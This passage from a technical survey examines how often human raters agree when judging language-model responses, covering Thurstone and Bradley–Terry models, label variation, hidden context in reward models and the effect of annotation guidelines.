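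So the judges rarely contradicted each other outright. They disagreed much more often about whether the difference was large enough to matter.

The mix of models probably also helped push agreement between people up to 81%. The six models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a base model that was not trained to follow instructions and won only 2.1% of its coding comparisons. Zheng and colleagues don't report how agreement between people varied with the gap in strength between models, but they do report this for GPT-4 acting as a judge. Its agreement with people rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Agreement between people probably follows the same pattern, as it did in OpenAI's summary project.

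When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, the team also showed them its explanation. They found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those who were willing to change had presumably missed something, but others may have given way to a fluent argument, so the 34% can't serve as an error rate for the human judges.

GPT-4's agreement with arena visitors and with the MT-Bench judges also gives a rough comparison of the two groups. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time and with MT-Bench judges 85% of the time on the first question. With ties included, the rates were 64% and 66%. This is weak evidence because the prompts and some of the models were different, but it fits the finding from code that visitors' votes are not much noisier than experts'.

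### Screened raters in HREF

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs. One answer in every pair came from a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, and the other from one of 32 models of very different sizes. The team balanced the pairs so that the other answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. Raters could choose a tie but did so only 4.9% of the time.

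The raters were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and a record of approved work on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Fifty people took a test of ten pairs of responses in which one was obviously better, and candidates needed at least nine right. The team kept 16. Such a test separates careful raters from careless ones quite well, since someone who gets 90% of easy pairs right passes about 74% of the time and someone who gets 70% right passes about 15%.

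Lyu and colleagues compared each rater's choice with the most common choice among the other three. The two matched 67.0% of the time on average. If every rater has the same chance of choosing the more popular answer on every pair, this implies that two raters would agree about 62% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.25.

That agreement rate is low for raters who had just passed a test with demanding rules, and it is below the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for its screened contractors. The test used easy pairs, so it could show who was paying attention but not how they would choose between two competent answers that differ in length, tone and level of detail. Lyu and colleagues did not collect judgments from people who failed the test, so *HREF* doesn't show how much the screening raised agreement.

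Agreement varied with the kind of request:

| Task | Agreement with the other three raters |
|---|---|
| Open questions | 59.5% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Combining several documents | 62.8% |
| Summarising | 63.4% |
| Writing a text | 66.3% |
| Classification | 69.8% |
| Rewriting | 69.9% |
| Checking facts | 71.0% |
| Questions about a given text | 71.9% |
| Extracting information | 73.8% |
| Reasoning about numerical data | 74.3% |

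Most tasks at the bottom have answers that a rater can verify. The tasks at the top allow many good answers, and Lyu and colleagues think that raters applied different standards to them. The same 16 people produced a spread of 15 points across these tasks, which is as large as many of the differences between projects.

An automated judge that combined several methods matched the human majority 69.4% of the time, slightly more often than a person did. The team picked the best method for each task using the same human judgments it tested the judge against, which favours the automated judge.

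### What a reversal of order measures

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, a test that needs no correct answers. It shows a judge each pair of answers in both orders and counts the pairs as inconsistent if the judge changes which answer it prefers, or prefers one answer in one order and calls a tie in the other. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76% of pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25%.

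When Feng and colleagues applied the test to people, the verdicts conflicted at a rate of 0.332, so they matched on about 67% of pairs. For an automated judge, this kind of figure measures the consistency of a single judge. For people, its meaning depends on who saw the second order. If one person judged both orders, a mismatch is a self-contradiction and the figure measures test-retest agreement. If different annotators judged the two orders, the 67% is an agreement rate between raters and is no evidence that any individual was inconsistent. The figure also equals the MT-Bench rate for follow-up questions with ties included, so two different people would be expected to produce it.

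If raters share a position bias toward the first answer, they agree more often when they see the answers in the same order and less often when they see them in opposite orders. The same raters judging the same pairs can therefore have a lower agreement rate when the order is reversed between raters than when it is fixed.

Feng and colleagues' other measure counts how many verdicts one would have to change to get a consistent ranking. Six answers to a question make 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. For people, the count reached 6.5 on complex tasks. An inconsistency rate of 0.332 means that about five pairs per question got different verdicts in the two orders, and each of those requires at least one change. If the two figures describe the same questions, most of the 6.5 comes from these mismatches. The rest could come from cycles, in which A beats B, B beats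 C and C beats A. If different people supplied the verdicts, a cycle can appear even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

### Why the coefficients range from 0.17 to 0.97

Published coefficients outside training data differ far more than the agreement rates above. Three studies show how far apart they can be.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, recruited 30 people on Prolific to judge 200 pairs of short texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests. An average of three people judged each pair, choosing the text they thought would make readers more strongly want the United States to support Hong Kong. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.170.

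Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, had 100 students each judge the same 400 pairs of answers. Each pair had an AI answer and a real answer from a question-and-answer site such as Quora or Reddit, and students chose the one they would prefer to like or endorse. The average kappa between two students was 0.672, 0.760 or 0.727, depending on how the team had produced the AI answers.

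In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 single responses from 0 to 100. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939.

Both a kappa and a correlation can be converted into an approximate rate of agreement on a choice between two options. Reversing the earlier shortcut converts kappa into an agreement rate of (1 + kappa)/2. If two people's scores are normally distributed with correlation r, they will rank two randomly chosen responses in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

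| Study | Judgment | Coefficient | Approximate agreement on a two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Which political text is more effective | Kappa 0.170 | 59% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which answer the rater would like or endorse | Kappa 0.672 to 0.760 | 84% to 88% |
| Tiwari | Score for one response | Correlation 0.967 | 92% |

On this common measure, the three studies' results still range from little better than guessing to near certainty. Part of the difference between the reported numbers comes from the use of different scales, because a correlation of 0.967 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.84. The rest must come from what the raters judged.

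The difference in quality between the two responses probably affects agreement most. Lin and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 7B that they had trained with a method that changes only a tiny fraction of its parameters, so they expected small differences. Both texts in a pair also had the same opening and topic. Tiwari's responses came from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and answered 100 questions, including some on maths and factual knowledge. Some responses were presumably right and others nonsense, which are easy to tell apart.

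A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and all raters make errors of the same size. A correlation of 0.967 then means that the variance of the errors is about 3.4% of the variance in quality. Now give the same raters, with the same errors, responses whose quality varies less:

| Spread in quality | Correlation between raters | Agreement on which response is better |
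|---|---|---|
| As in Tiwari's study | 0.97 | 92% |
| One fifth as wide | 0.54 | 68% |
| One tenth as wide | 0.23 | 57% |

The raters are equally careful in every row, yet agreement falls from the top of the published range to below Lin and colleagues' 59%. Pairwise comparisons narrow the spread in this way because both responses answer the same prompt, whereas Tiwari's correlation also includes the differences between easy and hard questions. In practice, raters' errors may also grow or shrink with the spread. Feng and colleagues found that 20 graduate-level researchers needed 7.3 minutes per comparison when different models had written the answers, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written all of them.

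Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. Lin and colleagues asked people to predict how a text would affect other readers, which requires guessing strangers' politics, while rating the quality of a factual answer does not. But the type of question can't explain the high kappas in Zhang and colleagues' study, because "which would you like" is a question of taste, and one would expect people's tastes to differ.

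The students did not agree simply because AI answers are easy to recognise. A majority thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of pairs with unedited AI answers, and in 69% after the team rewrote the AI answers to explain less. Agreement was no lower for the rewritten answers (kappa 0.727, against 0.672 for the unedited ones). The students came from one university and regularly used such sites, so similar habits may have raised their agreement, and a more varied group would probably agree less.

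Tiwari also reports a reliability coefficient of 0.996 for the human scores. That is for the average of all nine raters, and the coefficient for a single rater works out to about 0.965. Even this is unusually high for people using a 100-point scale, and Tiwari does not say who the raters were or whether they trained together.

Low agreement between people can also make an automated judge look better than it is. Lin and colleagues found a kappa of 0.219 between GPT-4 and individual people, slightly above the 0.170 between people, and concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human raters. But 0.170 is an easy standard to meet. If raters can barely tell the texts apart, a judge that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other may not be able to either.

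## The view that disagreement is random error around a shared quality

People who train reward models usually treat disagreement between raters as noise. On this view, each response has a quality, all raters try to judge that same quality, and each judgment includes some random error. When two raters choose differently, one of them has picked the worse response.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a comparison of preference datasets, uses the simplest version of this view. It imitates rater noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the data, so a mistake is equally likely on every pair. Reward models did no worse with some labels swapped. With 30% of the labels swapped in one dataset, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

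*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who err more often when two responses have similar scores. A rater's chance of picking the higher-scored response follows the same curve that a reward model uses, with the gap in score multiplied by β, which sets how accurate the raters are. At β = 0 they guess at random. At β = 1, the default in the experiments, they are right 95% of the time when the gap is three units.

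### Thurstone's model of a judgment

The idea of a noisy judgment around a fixed value comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two items does not always give the same answer. His examples included weights, shades of gray, handwriting and English compositions. He proposed that the excellence an observer perceives in an item fluctuates around a typical value. The observer picks whichever item seems better at that moment, so the one with the lower typical value sometimes wins.

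Thurstone defined his scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The share of judgments in favour of specimen 1 then shows how far apart the two typical values are:

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the fluctuations around them. ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations in a single judgment. x is the point on the standard normal distribution that corresponds to the observed share, so 73% gives an x of 0.61.

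The correlation can be positive or negative. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and this shared error cancels when they are compared. But an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought both effects were small for complex material such as handwriting and set ρ to zero. If the two spreads are also equal, the formula simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41x, measured in units of that spread. A specimen that wins 73% of the time is then 0.87 units better.

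Thurstone's law describes one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each person judges a pair once, he had to assume that different people's perceptions of a specimen vary around a common value, much as one person's do. He considered this safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Applying the law to a dataset with one judgment per pair, collected from dozens of contractors, requires the same assumption.

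### The Bradley–Terry model and why developers use it

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive worth π, and item i beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). If the scores are the logarithms of the worths, this is the same curve that reward models use. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in the 1920s.

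The model also fits Thurstone's account of a judgment, in which the perceived quality of a response is its score plus a random error. If the errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, and this gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

The choice between the models hardly matters in practice, because they give very similar results (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model with equal spreads predicts 89%.

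Developers have several reasons to prefer the Bradley–Terry version. Its formula needs no integral, so it takes little compute to fit with the methods used to train neural networks. If the schedule of comparisons is known, the scores can be estimated from each item's number of wins without losing any information. The odds also multiply along a chain, so if A is favoured 2 to 1 over B, and B is favoured 3 to 1 over C, then A is favoured 6 to 1 over C. An arena can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

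Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, but it still relies on this formula. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that DPO assumes a Bradley–Terry model with the same amount of noise on every prompt.

Khorasani and colleagues let the noise level vary by prompt and divide each score gap by it. More noise moves the choice toward 50–50. But only the ratio of gap to noise can be estimated from the choices, so a 60–40 split could come from a small gap on a clear request or a larger gap on a confusing one. Most prompts have only one pair of responses, which is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the team fitted a single function that estimates the noise level from the prompt. On 800 test prompts, the resulting model beat a version with constant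 noise 57.7% of the time, as judged by an automated reward model. The team does not claim that the fitted values measure the raters' actual noise.

### From agreement to accuracy

If disagreement is random error, agreement between raters shows how often one rater is right. The calculation depends on how the errors are spread over the pairs of responses.

Suppose first that a rater picks the better response with probability p on every pair and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement A is

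A = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)², and therefore

p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

The term 2A − 1 is the shortcut for kappa, so a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to 75% accuracy in this model.

Now suppose instead that the true gap in quality varies from pair to pair and follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Each rater perceives the true gap plus a normally distributed error of their own. Let r be the correlation between two raters' perceived gaps, which equals the share of the variation in perceived gaps that comes from the true gaps. Two raters choose the same response when their perceived gaps have the same sign, and the formula that converted Tiwari's correlation into an agreement rate gives the probability:

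A = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To get accuracy, replace the second rater with someone who sees the true gap exactly. Only one side of the comparison now contains error, so the correlation rises from r to √r:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

For 73% agreement, r is sin(0.23π), or 0.66. Its square root is 0.81, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

| Agreement between raters | Accuracy if errors are equally likely on every pair | Correlation r between perceived gaps | Accuracy if gaps and errors are normal |
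|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 0.40 | 72% |
| 70% | 82% | 0.59 | 78% |
| 73% | 84% | 0.66 | 80% |

The second model gives a lower estimate of accuracy because it allows for both easy and hard pairs. Easy pairs raise agreement more than they raise accuracy. If raters are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 65% on the other half, their accuracy is 80%. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 54.5% of the hard ones, or 72.5% overall. The equal-error formula would estimate their accuracy at 83.5% from that agreement rate. As long as errors are independent, any variation in difficulty makes this formula overestimate accuracy.

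Both formulas also assume that the two people are equally accurate. This matters for the 63% in the table, which is Anthropic's rate of agreement between crowd workers and researchers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the equal-error model would put the crowd workers at 66% accuracy instead of 75%.

### Disagreement should gather on near-equal pairs

In the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, choices approach 50–50 as the gap in quality shrinks. Raters should therefore disagree mostly on pairs of about equal quality and rarely when one response is much better.

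Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from OpenAI's summary data. On one pair, 22 judgments split 11–11, and on another, all 22 favoured the same summary. The same error rate on every pair can hardly explain the even split. Raters in that project agreed with each other 72% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of 83% on every pair. At that accuracy, 22 judgments would split 11–11 about once in 3,500 pairs, and the dataset's 64,832 judgments are enough for fewer than 3,000 pairs with 22 judgments each.

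Gooding and Mansoor also trained four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs. The four sets were the pairs with the lowest agreement, the pairs with the highest, pairs covering the whole range of agreement, and random pairs. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate on held-out comparisons. Its scores had rank correlations of −0.13 to 0.29 with experts' ratings of other summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for the model trained on the whole range. These results would be expected if raters were close to guessing on the most divided pairs, but also if they had opposite tastes, since a model learns as little from contradictory labels as from random ones.

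Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, tested the prediction more directly, using separability, a measure of how easy it is to tell two models' outputs apart. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from each model and scored how similar the responses were within each model and between the two models. Separability is the higher of the two within-model similarities minus the between-model similarity. It is high when at least one model writes much the same thing each time and the other writes something different.

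The team hired 30 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task showed a news article or a dialogue and five pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair from each model. Raters chose the better summary or "no preference", and the order on screen was random. The study used four combinations of models and texts:

| Models | Texts | Average separability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | News articles | About 0.2 |
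| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | Dialogues | In between |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | Dialogues | In between |
| GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL | News articles | About 0.7 |

Each combination had 50 texts, and three people judged each text, which gave 600 sets of five choices. A set scored zero for consistency if the rater preferred each model at least once. Otherwise its score was the share of the five pairs on which the rater had a preference.

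Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower. At around 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent for every combination, and perfectly consistent sets became more common as separability rose. Choices were less consistent on dialogues than on news at every level. Three automated judges showed a similar pattern, but their choices between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B stayed inconsistent even at higher separability.

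On the 100 news articles, raters picked the same model all five times in 46% of cases. A rater who guessed and never chose "no preference" would do so about 6% of the time. A rater with an 86% chance of picking one particular model on each pair, independently each time, would do so about 46% of the time.

The study only partly supports the prediction, because it measures something other than random error. Each rater compared five different pairs of summaries, so a rater who switched models might have correctly noticed that the usually weaker model had written the better summary that time. Separability also measures how different the texts are, and two very different summaries can be equally good. Ghosh and colleagues tested only English summaries, and with three raters per text they could not estimate agreement precisely.

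They also weighted votes by separability when calculating Elo ratings. A vote at a separability of 0.4 kept its normal weight, one at 0.2 counted as 0.46 of a vote, and one at 0.7 counted as 1.7 votes. The gaps between the four models narrowed, but the team called this a pilot because it used few ratings.

Khorasani and colleagues later tested this view on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2. Its raters also mark how strongly they prefer a response. For each pair, the researchers set one rater's choice aside and kept the pair if all the others favoured the same response. The rater set aside agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference was slight, and 100% of the time when it was stronger. All the dissent was on weak preferences, as the error view predicts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found in a different experiment that people also repeated their own slight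 preferences less reliably.

But the agreement in HelpSteer3 is suspiciously high. The published counts imply that all three raters favoured the same response on 2,349 of the 2,467 pairs in the test. Any two raters agreed about 97% of the time, compared with around 70% elsewhere. Nvidia removed the most contested samples from HelpSteer2, and a similar filter on HelpSteer3 would produce this pattern automatically. It would remove pairs where one rater opposed two strong preferences but keep those where the two preferences were slight.

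### More raters should recover one order

If errors are independent, they partly cancel when several people judge the same pair, so a majority should be right more often than one rater. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. If researchers are as accurate as raters, the normal model predicts 75% for the majority and the equal-error model predicts 78%.

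That fit does not show that the disagreement was error. Suppose raters never make mistakes, but in each pair 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other. Two people would then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time. The arithmetic is the same if 83% is instead each person's chance of being right, so agreement between different people can't show which explanation is correct.

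The error view also predicts that one set of scores fits everyone's choices. One check that Bradley describes compares the win rates predicted by such a model with the observed rate for each pair of items. In a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one about 36% of the time. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it failed, one item often had a feature that the others lacked, and that feature seemed to influence the choices.

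The other check compares groups of judges. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times:

| | Diet 1 wins | Diet 2 wins | Diet 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Judge 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Both | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The two judges' combined results show no clear difference between the diets. But a difference between judges as large as theirs would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Judge 1 disliked the diet that judge 2 liked best, so an analyst who pooled their choices would have mistaken two opposite preferences for noise. A developer can run this check only if each person makes many comparisons and they judge some of the same items.

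### Errors that raters share

The main objection to calculating accuracy from agreement is that raters may make the same mistakes. Both formulas assume independent errors. If raters share a preference unrelated to quality, such as a taste for longer answers, the resulting agreement raises the calculated accuracy.

Under the normal model, raters who agree 73% of the time have an r of 0.66, meaning that they share 66% of the variation in their perceived gaps. The calculation above assumes that all of this shared variation reflects true quality, which gives an accuracy of 80%. If a third of it is instead shared error, accuracy falls to 73%. If half of it is, accuracy is just under 70%, and if all of it is, raters do no better than guessing, although they still agree 73% of the time.

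Ghosh and colleagues found a possible case of shared error among the automated judges, which always preferred GPT-3.5 to FLAN-T5-XXL. People sometimes preferred FLAN-T5-XXL when separability was low. The researchers suggest that the judges may have favoured their own model family, since two of the three were GPT models. But the judges could also have been this consistent because GPT-3.5's summaries were better every time and the people made the mistakes.

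One reply is that quality means what people perceive. Looking back on his work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" and adds that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency. If the aim is to predict which response visitors to an arena will prefer, the ranking should include preferences that nearly everyone shares.

This reply changes the meaning of accuracy, so that the 80% becomes the probability that one rater picks the response a majority of similar raters would choose. A developer who wants correct answers needs an outside standard, because raters who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer. Anthropic's crowd workers, for example, preferred responses with broken web links.

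Comparing raters with researchers partly tests whether raters share an error. If raters shared an error that researchers did not, they would agree with each other more often than with the researchers. In OpenAI's summary project the two rates were almost the same, 72% and 73%, so any error confined to the raters was probably small. The comparison cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers both make, which is a concern here because Stiennon and colleagues had trained the raters to match the researchers' choices.

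## The view that disagreement reflects real differences between people and requests

Two raters can choose different responses and both be right, because one may want a short answer and the other a thorough one, or they may read an ambiguous request differently. On this view, an 80–20 split reflects real differences among the people who use language models, and a developer who treats the 20% as mistakes trains the model to ignore what those people want.

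### Human label variation

The idea comes from research on labelling text, where researchers usually collect several labels for each item and treat the most common one as the truth. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that this works for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb, but not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She defined human label variation as plausible variation between people's labels, and kept "error" for differences caused by things like lapses of attention. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be valid.

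To apply this distinction, a researcher has to know why a person chose a label, which the label alone doesn't show. Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an open problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) extends her argument to the comparisons used to train language models. It argues that developers should keep each rater's labels separate, and notes that major developers almost stopped describing their raters after 2022.

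In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a question about Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The team had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on local and value-laden topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

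That figure is weak evidence of differing viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. People who accept both responses may also all prefer the same one. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because those in the team's examples reflect coherent local, practical or cultural concerns.

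### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* also examines why raters disagreed on the diverging pairs, which make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of them then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so they too disagreed often, in their case about the causes.

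| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes the server, the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot: a numbered list against headings | 20% | 32% |
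| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Physically disciplining a pet: one response rejects the idea, the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A garbled sum: one response declines, the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
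| Refusals | Complying against refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A question with a prejudiced premise: one response reframes it, the other rejects it | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and broken output | A maths question: the responses name different algorithms | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. The researchers conclude that individual tastes and readings of the prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. But they inferred these causes without collecting new judgments from raters. Two responses can differ in length even if length didn't decide anyone's choice, so the table shows what people could have disagreed about.

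Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These cases are better evidence of real differences, because random error should mostly divide raters when two responses are about equally good, and strong preferences should be rare in those cases. But confident raters can still be wrong, for instance when one of them overlooks a factual mistake.

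One way to tell the two apart would be to check whether the same two people repeatedly disagree on the same kind of pair. HelpSteer2 can't be used for this. About 1,000 people each judged an average of 75 of its 12,000 pairs, so any two of them would share less than one pair on average if Nvidia assigned pairs at random.

### How reward models score these pairs

The same researchers trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on held-out pairs. A model that had learned how much people differ would give similar scores to two responses that people disagree about. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher in MultiPref. One model learned from the majority's choice on each pair and the other from every rater's choice.

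| Type of pair | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every choice |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 66% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% |

Training on every choice made the models less confident overall, but they were still as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where raters agreed. They could detect when two responses were similar, but not when two responses differed in ways that divide people.

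Automated judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner about as often on pairs where raters diverged (73.8%) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). The judge's choice can also favour one reasonable way of handling a request over another. For underspecified requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify.

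### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when raters differ. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples are the rater's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful response.

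They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count. In voting theory, a candidate's Borda count gives it points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here it is equivalent to a response's average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

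Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism. Each student always chooses the response worth more to them.

| Response | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Average win rate |
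|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on essays | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Advice on campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Information on the Pell Grant | 1 | 12 | 3.2 | 20% |

The grant response has the highest average value, but it gets only 20% of the votes against each of the others. The reward model therefore ranks it last and favours the essay advice. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though no student misjudged the responses.

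More data wouldn't solve this, because a choice doesn't record how much a person cares. If the grant information were worth 4 to low-income students instead of 12, they would make the same choices, but its average value would fall to 1.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

Average value isn't always the better target either, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence, but it can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

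Pooling recovers the ranking by average value if the hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every response. Thurstone's observer meets this condition when the spreads are equal, so simple random error does little harm in a large dataset. Pooling can fail when a group favors particular responses, as in the grant example.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that A beats B is

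P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero and the spreads estimated from the text. If the predicted spreads are large, something missing from the data is affecting the choices.

The team tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data by calculating the share of the variation in value that the text of the response explains. This share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both without labels to tell them apart. The lower share for the third model shows that the method detected the mixture of two questions.

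They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

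The same caution would not help the low-income students. Raters disagree about the grant response, so the bottom of its range is low, and a cautious model would score it even lower. Carelessness and a real difference in taste can also produce the same range, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count a rater's random errors as hidden context too.

The method was less successful on pairs that divide individual raters. *Diverging Preferences* reports a detection score, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

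| Model, tested on MultiPref | Matches raters' choices | Detects diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Single score, every choice | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method | 53.3% | 0.549 |
| Mean and spread, revised training method | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The revised method uses ties and the strength of each preference, which the original ignores. It treats a gap of less than half a unit between two responses' values as a tie, a gap of up to 1.5 units as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It also allows the values of two similar responses to be correlated, as Thurstone did. The revised model detects some divisive pairs without losing accuracy, but its score of 0.615 is too low to identify individual pairs reliably.

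### Whether clearer guidelines would remove the disagreement

A developer could object that raters differ because nobody told them what "better" means. If so, clearer guidelines should remove that ambiguity, and the remaining differences would be errors.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

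| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but the short definition removed none. People who had only the definition disagreed on mostly the same posts as those who gave their own opinion, so they probably relied on their own views.

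The effect is smaller for comparisons of responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method that trains on helpfulness and safety separately. Crowd workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

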